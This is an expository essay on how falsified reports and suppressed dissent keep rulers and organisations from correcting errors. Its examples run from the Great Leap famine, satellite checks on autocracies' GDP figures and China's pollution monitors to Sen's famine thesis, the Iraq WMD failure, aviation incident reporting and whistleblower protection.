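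Suppose a greedy ruler can steal 10 now, and that keeping office is worth 30 to him. Citizens are too weak to revolt, but his backers could easily replace him. If the backers can't tell whether he is greedy, they judge him by his policies, so he governs well to keep their support. If they know he is greedy, they will remove him whatever he does, in the hope of getting someone better. He then has nothing to gain from governing well, so he steals the 10.

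The result depends on the backers being strong. If a coup would be too risky for them, knowing the ruler's character makes much less difference. Citizens who would revolt against bad policies can also restrain a greedy ruler, even when his backers know what he is like. And the good conduct that results from the backers' ignorance of his character may only be temporary. The model has two periods, and a greedy ruler who behaves well in the first takes what he can in the second.

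Gilli and Li offer this as one reason dictators often get worse with time, and give the Shah of Iran, Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt as examples. They acknowledge other explanations, including advisers who increasingly hide bad news. Mugabe fits their mechanism only partly. Strong backers who know a ruler is greedy should remove him quickly, but Zimbabwe's economy was already collapsing by 1999, and the army didn't force him out until 2017.

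## Falsified figures and the Great Leap famine

People who fear a ruler may hide facts from him, such as the size of a harvest, as well as their opinions. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The famine that followed was the deadliest in history, with estimates of the death toll ranging from 16.5 to 45 million. Many records of grain, population and purges from those years survive, so researchers can examine how far officials lied about the harvests, why, and when the government found out.

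### How officials learned to exaggerate

In 1957 Mao invited people to criticise the Communist Party. The amount of criticism surprised him, and in June the party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign against the critics. By 1958 it had branded nearly half a million people "rightists", and it took their jobs and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the party applied the label mainly for criticism of official policies, especially the state's grain purchases. In 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average.

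Senior leaders were also punished for disagreeing. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had argued for slower growth, and in 1958 Mao forced them to confess their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, a keen supporter of Mao's plans, joined the Politburo. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that these cases showed everyone else in the party that disagreement would be punished.

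Local officials then began to compete to report the largest harvests. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes of wheat per hectare, and officials in Guangdong 450 tonnes of rice. China's real average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. People called such an announcement "launching a sputnik", after the Soviet satellite, and the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, celebrated hundreds of them.

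Fan and colleagues compared the grain harvests that 22 provinces reported to the central government in 1958 with later, corrected figures. Every province had exaggerated. Jilin, which specialised in heavy industry and had less need to impress with its grain harvest, overstated it by 13%. Sichuan reported twice what it had grown, and Shandong overstated its harvest by 308%. Together the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tonnes but had produced about 186 million. Estimates cited by He and Wu put the national figure 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959.

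The leaders knew that some of this was boasting. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that, allowing for exaggeration, he expected 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million, so even the guaranteed minimum was 88% too high. Unlike the rational boss in Prendergast's model, Mao did not discount the reports enough, and Fan and colleagues suggest that this was due to wishful thinking.

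### How false reports took food from villages

Exaggerated harvest figures did more harm because they increased the amount of grain the state took from villages. The state was the only legal buyer of grain, and it decided how much each area had to sell. From 1955 to 1957, it based these quotas on normal yields and fixed them for three years. In 1958, it began to base them on forecasts of the coming harvest, and it demanded 80 to 90% of villages' supposed surplus.

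Suppose a group of villages grows 1,000 tonnes and needs 700 for food and seed. If the state takes 85% of the other 300, the villages keep 745 tonnes. The next year they grow only 850. If officials report this honestly, the quota falls to about 128 tonnes and the villages keep 722, which is still enough. If officials report 1,500 tonnes, the villages appear to have 800 to spare, the quota rises to 680, and they keep 170.

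Officials who had announced record harvests now had to deliver the grain. They accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes, interrogated heads of households and cut off rations. The state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the harvest was 13% smaller.

The false figures also led the government to make the shortage worse. Leaders worried about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed resting some of the land. The area planted with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The state moved millions of farm workers into industry. It also exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

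The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, challenged Mao in July 1959 at a party meeting in Lushan. In a long letter, he criticised the Great Leap's excesses and the false reports of high yields, but he didn't mention famine. Mao purged him and began another campaign against "rightists". Local officials went on reporting good harvests and concealed the deaths.

Beijing had few ways to learn of the famine other than official reports. It had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices could have revealed a shortage. The newspapers printed only successes, and local officials staged the tours on which leaders inspected the countryside. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, told his provincial directors to report whatever agricultural figures pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later. Some officials reported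 grain shortages in 1959, and the central government told them to find their own solutions. A few months later, the same officials reported that the problem was under control, although the famine in their areas had got worse.

### Working out who knew

Fan and colleagues inferred what officials knew in 1959 from how they distributed grain. The central government decided how much each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials could decide, without telling the central government, how much of the remaining grain to return to hungry villages. If both groups knew where people were starving and wanted to help, the central government should have taken less grain from those provinces, and provincial officials should have returned more to villages.

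Fan and colleagues tested this with provincial records from 1954 to 1966. In slightly simplified form, they estimated

y_it = Σ_s β_s (F_it × Year_s) + γX_it + a_i + δ_t + ε_it

y_it is either the grain that left province i in year t or the grain that went back to its villages, each measured against its 1955–57 average. F_it is the severity of the famine. Year_s is 1 in year s and 0 otherwise, so each β_s measures how strongly grain flows responded to the famine in that year. X_it covers population, rainfall and similar factors, a_i allows for lasting differences between provinces, and δ_t allows for events that affected the whole country. The table uses the fall in the harvest to measure severity. Each number is the change in the grain flow, in tonnes, for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell short of its 1955–57 average.

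| Year | Grain taken out of the province | Grain returned to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 (could be chance) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (could be chance) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests, the central government took much less grain from the provinces that had lost most. It made no such allowance in 1959 or 1960. When Fan and colleagues measured the famine by deaths rather than lost harvests, they found that the worst-hit provinces sent out more grain than others in 1959. Provincial officials were already returning grain to the villages that year, so many of them were hiding a famine from their superiors while trying to relieve it. They could not return much without revealing that their granaries held less than they had reported.

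The delay killed millions of people. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961, when relief came. Deaths fell in 1961 even though villages had less grain on average than in any of the three previous years. The government could have provided relief earlier, since its granaries held 16.5 million tonnes of grain in 1960.

### Fear and ambition

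He and Wu tested whether purges made officials exaggerate. Using local histories, they counted the victims of the Anti-Rightist Campaign in 1,389 counties, an average of 180 per county. They checked whether the state left each county less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, about what a person needs to survive. They compared counties before and during the Great Leap, allowing for population, rainfall, farm productivity and other differences.

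A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to fall below that level in a Great Leap year than one with 55 victims. Its death rate was about 8% higher, at roughly 28 deaths per thousand people a year instead of 26. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, showed no such link. This makes it less likely that the harsher counties were simply harsh in every way.

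But counties with many victims might have differed in ways the records don't show. He and Wu therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump at a boundary. Their boundary came from the civil war of 1946–49, when the Communists held the north and took the south only at the end. The boundary moved with the fighting, so counties just north and just south of it should have been similar in most other respects. Counties just to the south later had nearly twice as many purge victims, and their death rates in 1960 were about 22% higher.

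If purges explain the whole jump, doubling the number of victims raised a county's death rate in 1960 by about 38%. In the nationwide comparison, the same doubling is associated with a rise of less than 4%. The border estimate may be higher partly because it covers only the worst year and only counties near the line, but the gap still leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The border estimate is also valid only if the wartime line affected deaths solely through the purges. Officials in the south had served the party for less time and might have felt a greater need to prove themselves even without a purge. However, villages just south of the line had kept more grain than their northern neighbours before 1957 and kept less soon afterwards, which supports the purge explanation.

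The evidence on lying itself is weaker. He and Wu collected 1,888 record yields from 865 counties printed in the *People's Daily*. An increase from 55 to 226 purge victims raised a county's chance of appearing in the paper in a given Great Leap year by only about 2 percentage points, and on one of their two measures of purges this could fairly easily be due to chance. They found no sign that the purge led to more changes of county party secretary. It also removed too few people, and too arbitrarily, to fill the counties with true believers. He and Wu think it worked mainly by frightening the officials who kept their jobs.

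Hope of promotion pushed officials in the same direction. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, because full members had far more status, privileges and power, and the next step for a full member was the Politburo, which few people reached. In provinces run by alternates, excess grain purchases were about 3% higher and about 1.1 more people per thousand died. Kung and Chen calculate that political rank alone can explain about 17% of the excess death rate.

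### Quotas that could not change

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain the famine without relying on lies. They calculated that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. By their estimate, 804 was enough to prevent mass deaths. Some villages must therefore have had far less than others. Surprisingly, more people died in places that produced more food per head.

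Meng and colleagues blame the way the government set quotas. Suppose two counties each need 100 units of grain. Based on past harvests, planners expect 200 units from the first county and 120 from the second, so they set quotas of 100 and 20 to leave each with what it needs. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 160 and 96. If the quotas can't change, the first county keeps 60 units and the second keeps 76. The county with the better farmland has the worse famine, even though nobody falsified any figures.

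They estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the deaths. To avoid relying on falsified harvest figures, they also estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population, and found the same pattern. They attribute the rigid quotas to a weak state and to political tensions that made communication difficult. In terms of the four steps, the government could not act in time even on an honest report.

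Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas did change when the government knew about a bad harvest. After the floods of 1954, it cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in 0.45 million tonnes of grain. The government bought less grain from provinces with smaller harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. Reporting a flood was also much safer than reporting a failure of Mao's policy.

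The two accounts are compatible. Rigid quotas explain well which places starved, and false reports would have widened the gap between the expected harvest and the real one. But rigid quotas can't explain why the government planted less grain in 1959. Researchers' percentages for different explanations can't be added up, because some of the same deaths may count towards more than one.

### How much Mao knew

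Fan and colleagues believe that the central government was largely unaware of the famine until the end of 1960. The grain records can't prove this, because leaders who knew about the famine and didn't care would also have failed to send help. Fan and colleagues argue that Mao would not have accepted millions of deaths, since peasants were his main supporters and famines had brought down earlier dynasties. They add that he reversed his policies in 1961. But a leader who cared only about his position might also have reversed them once the famine threatened it.

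The historian Frank Dikötter takes the opposite view in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*. He writes that Mao received many reports about the horror in the countryside and still demanded more grain. At a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, Mao said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars doubt he meant this literally. He had just said that spreading resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap, so he may have meant concentrating them on fewer industrial projects.

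According to Thomas Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Mao knew a good deal early on. In late 1958 he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had caused epidemics and starvation. He recognised that officials did this partly because they feared being called rightists. He demanded that they fix these problems but would not give up the Great Leap, and after his clash with Peng he revived it along with an even harsher campaign against rightists.

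Local officials also made their own choices. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, used county records to dispute the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership. He still thought the leaders' zeal had contributed significantly to the deaths.

Much of this dispute comes from treating local starvation and a national grain shortage as the same fact. Mao knew by late 1958 that people were starving in some places. He probably didn't know in early 1959 that China had too little grain overall, because even a leader who cared nothing for the peasants would have ordered more grain planted if he had known. This argument is much weaker for 1960, when most of the victims died. By then Mao had punished the most senior person to tell him that the figures were false, and had renewed the pressure that he himself had blamed for the abuses.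 If he still didn't know about the national shortage in 1960, his own decisions were a large part of the reason.

Mao finally learned the truth from people outside the normal chain of command. At least a million people died in Xinyang, a district of Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders covered up the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of the deaths on 24 October 1960. He then sent colleagues around the country and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second most powerful leader, spent two months in his home area in early 1961 and came back convinced of the famine. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million tonnes in 1961.

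### Checking growth figures from space

Famines like this are rare, but many governments have reasons to falsify figures. Stalin had claimed that the Soviet Union had 168 million people. When the census of 1937 found only 162 million, he had officials responsible for it shot or sent to Siberia. The next census, in 1939, reported 171 million.

The economist Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for a more general pattern by comparing countries' reported economic growth with the light satellites detect at night. Richer places generally use more light, and a government can't easily fake that light. Suppose democracies typically report 3% growth when night light increases by 10%. If autocracies report 4% for the same increase, and nothing else about them explains the difference, they are probably exaggerating.

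Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so they would report a true rate of 2% as 2.7%. After 20 years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

Autocracies might also differ from democracies in how they use light, because of their industries, cities or electricity supply. Martinez allowed for many such differences and still found the gap. In an earlier draft, Martinez reported that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost eligibility for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at those times, and there is no obvious reason for street lighting to change at the same times.

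Other economists doubt that night light is accurate enough to support a precise figure. Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, argue that the link between light and output varies between countries with latitude, access to electricity and how people use light at night. Allowing for this markedly reduced their estimates of manipulation. They also found signs of manipulation in democracies, where overstating growth by 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people who intended to vote for the government. They found no such pattern in autocracies, where winning over voters matters less.

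Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, found that the link between night light and economic growth also depends on the size of the area, how urban it is, the period and the satellite. In the United States, night light has been falling while the economy grows. Satellites pass over long after most people have gone to bed, and they detect newly lit areas much better than increases in brightness where there was already light. Using data from an influential early study, Gibson and colleagues found that light explained only about 21% of the changes in countries' output over time, not the 77% first reported. In a separate paper, Gibson points out that the older satellites, whose data Martinez used, produced blurred images and could not measure the brightest city centres properly.

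Poor measurement would make the link between light and growth look weaker everywhere, but it would make autocracies' growth look exaggerated only if the errors, or the real use of light, differed between autocracies and democracies in ways that Martinez didn't allow for. That is possible, so the evidence that autocracies exaggerate more is stronger than the evidence for the 35% estimate.

Comparing ranks partly avoids the problem. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) treats a city as a likely exaggerator if it ranks higher in reported output than in night light. Cities exaggerated less where social media articles gave specific economic data, but articles about output without such data showed no such link. This is only a correlation, and officials who exaggerate may also discourage people from publishing figures.

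Night-light data also can't show who is being deceived. Mao's officials lied to their superiors, but a government that publishes a false growth rate may know the true one. China's premier Li Keqiang reportedly admitted that the country's official output figures were unreliable.

Early COVID-19 figures raised similar suspicions. By 30 June 2020 democracies had 48% of the world's population but had reported about 75% of the cases and 89% of the deaths. *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (2020) presents statistical signs that authoritarian governments manipulated their figures. The gap in totals is not direct evidence of manipulation, partly because democracies are more open to travel and trade, which spread the virus.

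### Automating China's pollution monitors

China's campaign against air pollution gave researchers a rare chance to compare the same official figures before and after they became hard to falsify. The country's leaders had begun to judge local officials partly on air quality, but local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to Beijing without an independent check, so they could report lower numbers or leave out the most polluted hours. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing started publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were usually higher than the official ones, and public distrust grew.

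From 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city made the change. They looked at PM10, particles up to 0.01 millimetres across, which the stations measured with the same equipment and method throughout.

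After automation, reported PM10 rose at once by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. The increase was 35% of the average after automation, and more than half of what cities had been reporting before. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, which means that the change was in the reporting rather than the air. Greenstone and colleagues analysed 74 cities separately and found clear signs of under-reporting in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more.

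Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced these results, which held up when they treated the weather and other factors differently. With some weather measures, they found a slight jump in the satellite data for part of the sample, but it was too small to matter and disappeared in the full sample.

Some of the underreporting of pollution may have been unintentional. Stations had needed only 12 hours of readings to report a daily average, so a careless bureau could have missed polluted hours by accident. The new rules required 20 hours. Whatever the cause, residents had been misinformed about the air they breathed. After automation, online searches for face masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 28%, though the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time.

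Automation made reports more accurate because the central government wanted to know what local officials were hiding. Officials can still try to cheat, for example by spraying water near a monitor, but they now have to distort a machine's readings, which can be checked against those from other stations. The network would offer much less protection if the central government itself wanted false readings, because it runs the network.

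## Do open institutions correct errors better?

China's pollution monitors sent accurate readings because leaders in Beijing wanted them. Open institutions, such as competitive elections, courts, a free press and independent auditors, should correct errors even when the people in charge don't want to hear about them. Their defenders argue that a society learns better from its mistakes when many people share power than when a few hold nearly all of it. This claim is easier to show for disasters that many voters can see than for slow, hidden or distant harm.

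### The argument and its missing step

One can set the argument out as follows:

1. Knowledge of what a policy does is scattered among many people, and no ruler can collect it all.
2. The people a policy harms usually notice the harm first.
3. If they can speak freely, their reports reach others, including people who could replace the ruler.
4. A ruler whom others can replace has a reason to respond.
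5. Societies that disperse power therefore correct errors better than societies that concentrate it.

A society can notice its faults because knowledge is spread among many people and victims are alert to harm. Free speech lets people report those faults, and the threat of removal, which was Popper's test, gives rulers a reason to act. None of these premises explains why anyone should believe a true report, and an open society also circulates many false ones.

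The premises also have exceptions. People who suffer harm may not know its cause. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains for decades, and their parents could not have noticed without scientists who measured lead in blood. Free speech does little for people whom nobody listens to. Voting leaders out is an imprecise way to correct policy, because each voter has one vote with which to judge hundreds of policies. Foreigners and future generations have no vote at all. The argument therefore works best when the harm is large, visible and quick, and falls on people whose votes count.

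### Voting, diversity and experiment

*The Epistemology of Democracy* (2012), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, compares three models of how a democracy could arrive at good decisions. One of them, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, relies on the number of voters. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two policies. A majority of 11 voters is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Voters who watch the same news tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps much less than the theorem implies.

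According to the "diversity trumps ability" theorem, under certain conditions a group of problem-solvers who think differently beats a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. Ten engineers at the retail chain's head office may all miss a fault that a clerk would find by using the software in a stockroom. But the theorem assumes that everyone recognises a better solution once somebody finds it, and the manager may not believe the clerk.

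Anderson prefers the model of the American philosopher John Dewey, who treated policies as experiments. In his model, citizens with different experiences discuss a problem, vote for a policy, see what it does and then use elections or protests to demand changes. She argues that this model accounts better for diversity, the way discussion and voting affect each other, and feedback after a decision. In one of her examples, men made most of the rules for village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal, although women collected most of the firewood. Rules that closed a forest completely meant the women had to walk much further or break them, a problem the men could have foreseen by asking the women.

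Dewey's model describes how a democracy can learn, but not how often real democracies do. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) reviewed the case for democracy as a way of making correct decisions and called for more empirical testing.

### Sen's claim about famines

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule, the last in 1943, but none after it became a democracy. China was in many ways doing better economically than India, but its government kept the policies of the Great Leap Forward for three years while millions died. Sen blamed this on the lack of opposition parties, a free press and multiparty elections.

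In Amartya Sen's account, a famine is easy to prevent if a government tries. Most victims starve because they have lost the income to buy food, so the government can save them by giving them paid work. India did this in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe also fed their people through droughts in the early 1980s. The government learns about the hunger from newspapers, and elections give it a reason to act.

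Other researchers have found possible exceptions. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, points out that Malawi had pluralist institutions when people starved there. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, cites the 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar as evidence against Sen. Whether these cases refute him depends partly on what counts as "substantial". By some counts the famine in Malawi killed fewer than a thousand people, and Sen's claim concerns far larger disasters.

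A count of African famines supports Sen, though less strongly than it first appears to. World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* lists 22 since independence. Thirteen occurred in countries without meaningful elections, eight in countries with unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy, and none in a liberal democracy with the full rule of law. But Africa has had few liberal democracies. If they made up 5% of the years studied and famines struck at random, the chance of finding no famines in liberal democracies would still be about one in three (0.95²² ≈ 0.32). Conflict may also explain part of the pattern, since 17 of the 22 famines happened during conflicts, which can destroy harvests and bring down democracies.

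The one case in an electoral democracy was in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, during the Boko Haram insurgency. The military controlled journalists' access to the area, and the people who starved had too few votes to have much influence on the federal government. A government may also hold back when rescuing a small group would raise taxes or food prices for everyone else.

Sen called famine the easiest case to analyse. India was much less successful against ordinary hunger and disease, which rarely make headlines. In 1989 he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's great famine had caused. Although China had a far deadlier disaster, its government had done more to prevent everyday deaths.

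### What happens when a leader dies

Economic growth allows a broader test, because a change of leader should affect growth less where institutions are strong enough to restrain or overrule a bad one. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They chose these deaths because they are unrelated to the state of the economy, whereas voters and coup plotters often remove leaders when the economy is doing badly. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it.

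Growth changes from one period to the next anyway. The variance of the change after a leader's death is

Var(after − before) = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly ups and downs in growth, and T is the number of years in each average. θ is the effect on growth of one standard deviation in a leader's quality, and ρ measures how similar successive leaders are. If leaders had no effect on growth, θ would be zero and only the first term would remain. When autocrats died, the variance was 1.62 times that term. With σ at about 6 percentage points, T at 5 and ρ at zero, this implies θ is about 2.1 percentage points of growth per year.

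The death of a democratic leader had no detectable effect on economic growth. The death of an autocrat had the strongest effect where no political party or legislature could restrain the leader. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year afterwards.

These results don't show that democracies grow faster. Some autocrats had been good for growth and others terrible, so their deaths raised growth by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* also finds that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, using data going back to 1789. The absence of an effect in democracies could be partly because a dead prime minister's successor often comes from the same party and continues the same policies, in which case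 growth might not change even if leaders mattered.

In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate each leader's effect on economic growth. They put the standard deviation of leader quality at 1.35 percentage points of growth in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference that could be due to chance. Growth in a typical autocracy varies by about 5 points from year to year for reasons unrelated to the leader, so over a four-year term luck alone typically moves average growth by about 2.5 points (5/√4), much more than leader quality does.

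For 93% of the leaders who served at least three years, Easterly and Pennings could not tell whether they had helped or harmed growth. In their simulations, judging leaders by average growth in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming all leaders were equally good. Deng Xiaoping, whom many credit with China's boom, did not stand out statistically, partly because China also grew quickly under other leaders. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), the published version, reaches the same conclusion with a different measure of uncertainty.

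This weakens the case for backing a "benevolent" dictator, because nobody can reliably identify one from growth figures. But it also weakens the premise about removal, because voters who dismiss a government after a bad year may be punishing it for bad luck, and those who keep one after a good year may be rewarding a leader who did harm.

### Elections or other checks

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist autocracies, in which an individual or small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, which have strong parties, legislatures or other institutions. From 1961 to 2010, average annual growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country about 64% richer than it would otherwise be.

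Blattman and colleagues then controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes and each country's recent economic record. They tried eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personal rule. Autocracies did not always grow more slowly than democracies, but whenever they did, personalist regimes accounted for the gap. If this pattern is causal, the important check on a ruler may be not the electorate but any group that can refuse the ruler, such as a party leadership.

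The data don't show that poor error correction caused the difference. Blattman and colleagues mention bad information and incompetent advisers as possible reasons, but their evidence points to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A businessman may refuse to build a factory because he expects the dictator to seize it, even if the dictator is well informed. The figures may also overstate growth in autocracies. If institutionalised autocracies overstated their growth by 35%, as Martinez estimated for autocracies in general, their true average would be about 1.7% rather than 2.31%.

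### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Congress authorised a war that month, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. They found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The United States made this disastrous mistake even though it was a democracy with a free press, an opposition party and several competing intelligence agencies.

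Some people had reported weaknesses in the evidence. Specialists at the US Energy Department doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The agencies' joint assessment included these objections. In it, the agencies also admitted that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the weapons programmes, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*. Two weeks before the invasion, the head of the UN's nuclear agency said that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The error went uncorrected mainly because decision-makers did not believe these reports or did not think them important enough to stop the war.

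Conditions before the Iraq War also made it hard for open institutions to work. The evidence about Iraq's weapons was secret, so few outsiders could check it. Most of the people a mistake would kill were Iraqis, who had no vote in American elections. After the attacks of September 2001, many American politicians were more afraid of looking weak than of being wrong about Iraq, so the threat of losing office pushed them towards war. *The New York Times* later admitted that some of its reporting on the weapons had not been rigorous enough.

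The United States then investigated itself. In January 2004, the man who had led the American search for the weapons told the Senate that nearly everyone had been wrong. His successor published a detailed report confirming this a month before the presidential election. President George W. Bush also set up the WMD Commission, which found the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission called their work "a major intelligence failure" and criticised both their conclusions and how they had reached them.

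The commission's co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, said that it had no authority to examine whether political leaders had misused the intelligence. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that one therefore couldn't tell whether the agencies needed more pushing, as the commission recommended, or whether the White House had already pushed them too hard. A Senate committee had found no evidence that officials pressured analysts to change their judgements, PBS (2004) reported. But an analyst who knows what the president hopes to hear may shade a report without any pressure, which a committee looking for threats will not detect.

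Open institutions did much better at admitting the mistake about Iraq's weapons than at preventing it. American officials publicly established within about a year of the invasion that the weapons did not exist, whereas China still banned a detailed history of the Great Leap famine half a century later. But people had already died in the war by then, and the leaders responsible kept their jobs when voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004 and Tony Blair's government in 2005.

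### Why a group may tie its own hands

After a failure, people often agree that someone should have listened to the dissenters, though they may have had good reasons of their own to silence them beforehand. Bénabou used his model of denial to explain why a group might protect dissent in advance, even though all its members will later want to punish the dissenter.

Suppose the six people preparing the retail chain's stock software now care three times as much about hope and dread (s = 1.5). They think there is a 90% chance that the software is sound (worth 100) and a 10% chance that it would do serious damage (−50), with the same payoffs as before. The table shows each person's total payoff, including the pleasure of looking forward to success.

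| | Software is sound | Software is faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group always faces bad news | 235 | 0 | 211.5 |
| The group denies bad news | 212.5 | 27.5 | 194 |

If the trial goes badly, all six feel better off in denial (27.5 rather than 0), so they would all agree to ignore the tester. But denial also makes good news harder to trust and so less enjoyable. Because success is much more likely than failure, denial leaves each person 17.5 worse off on average. Before the trial, all six should therefore vote for a rule that forces them to hear the result.

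Bénabou calls the unwillingness to listen the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. People become less willing to listen once they have done the work and can no longer change course, because bad news then only spoils their hopes. A group that could still benefit from changing course may also struggle to do so, because its members have to change together and may suspect the dissenter's motives. He suggests that a group can commit itself to hearing dissent through constitutional protection for speech, an independent press, devil's advocates and protection for whistleblowers.

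This holds only if people know they are prone to denial. Otherwise denial gives them 216.5 on average, more than facing the facts, and they see no reason to protect the tester. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the group. Customers who lose their orders get no pleasure from the team's optimism and have reason to demand protection for the tester even when the team does not.

### Confidential reports in aviation

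In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then asked pilots to report such near misses. Many pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

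Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports. This suggests that people will admit mistakes when the body they report to can't punish them. The effect on safety is harder to measure, since aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet.

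NASA's aviation safety reporting system mostly helps with reporting. NASA can send out a warning, but it can't order an airline to change its procedures. NASA's own managers missed warnings about the Challenger and Columbia space shuttles while the agency was running this system for aviation.

### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

A law that compensates whistleblowers can change the tester's decision. After he saw the manager punish a colleague, he expected to lose about £3,700 by speaking up and to gain £1,000. If a court would reliably repay three-quarters of his loss, his expected loss would fall to about £900 and he would speak up. If he thought he had only an even chance of winning the case, his expected loss would be about £2,300 and he would stay silent.

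The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. In more than four-fifths of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The economists found no sign that employees exposed more frauds after a 2002 law gave them more protection from dismissal, but the study included few cases from after the law.

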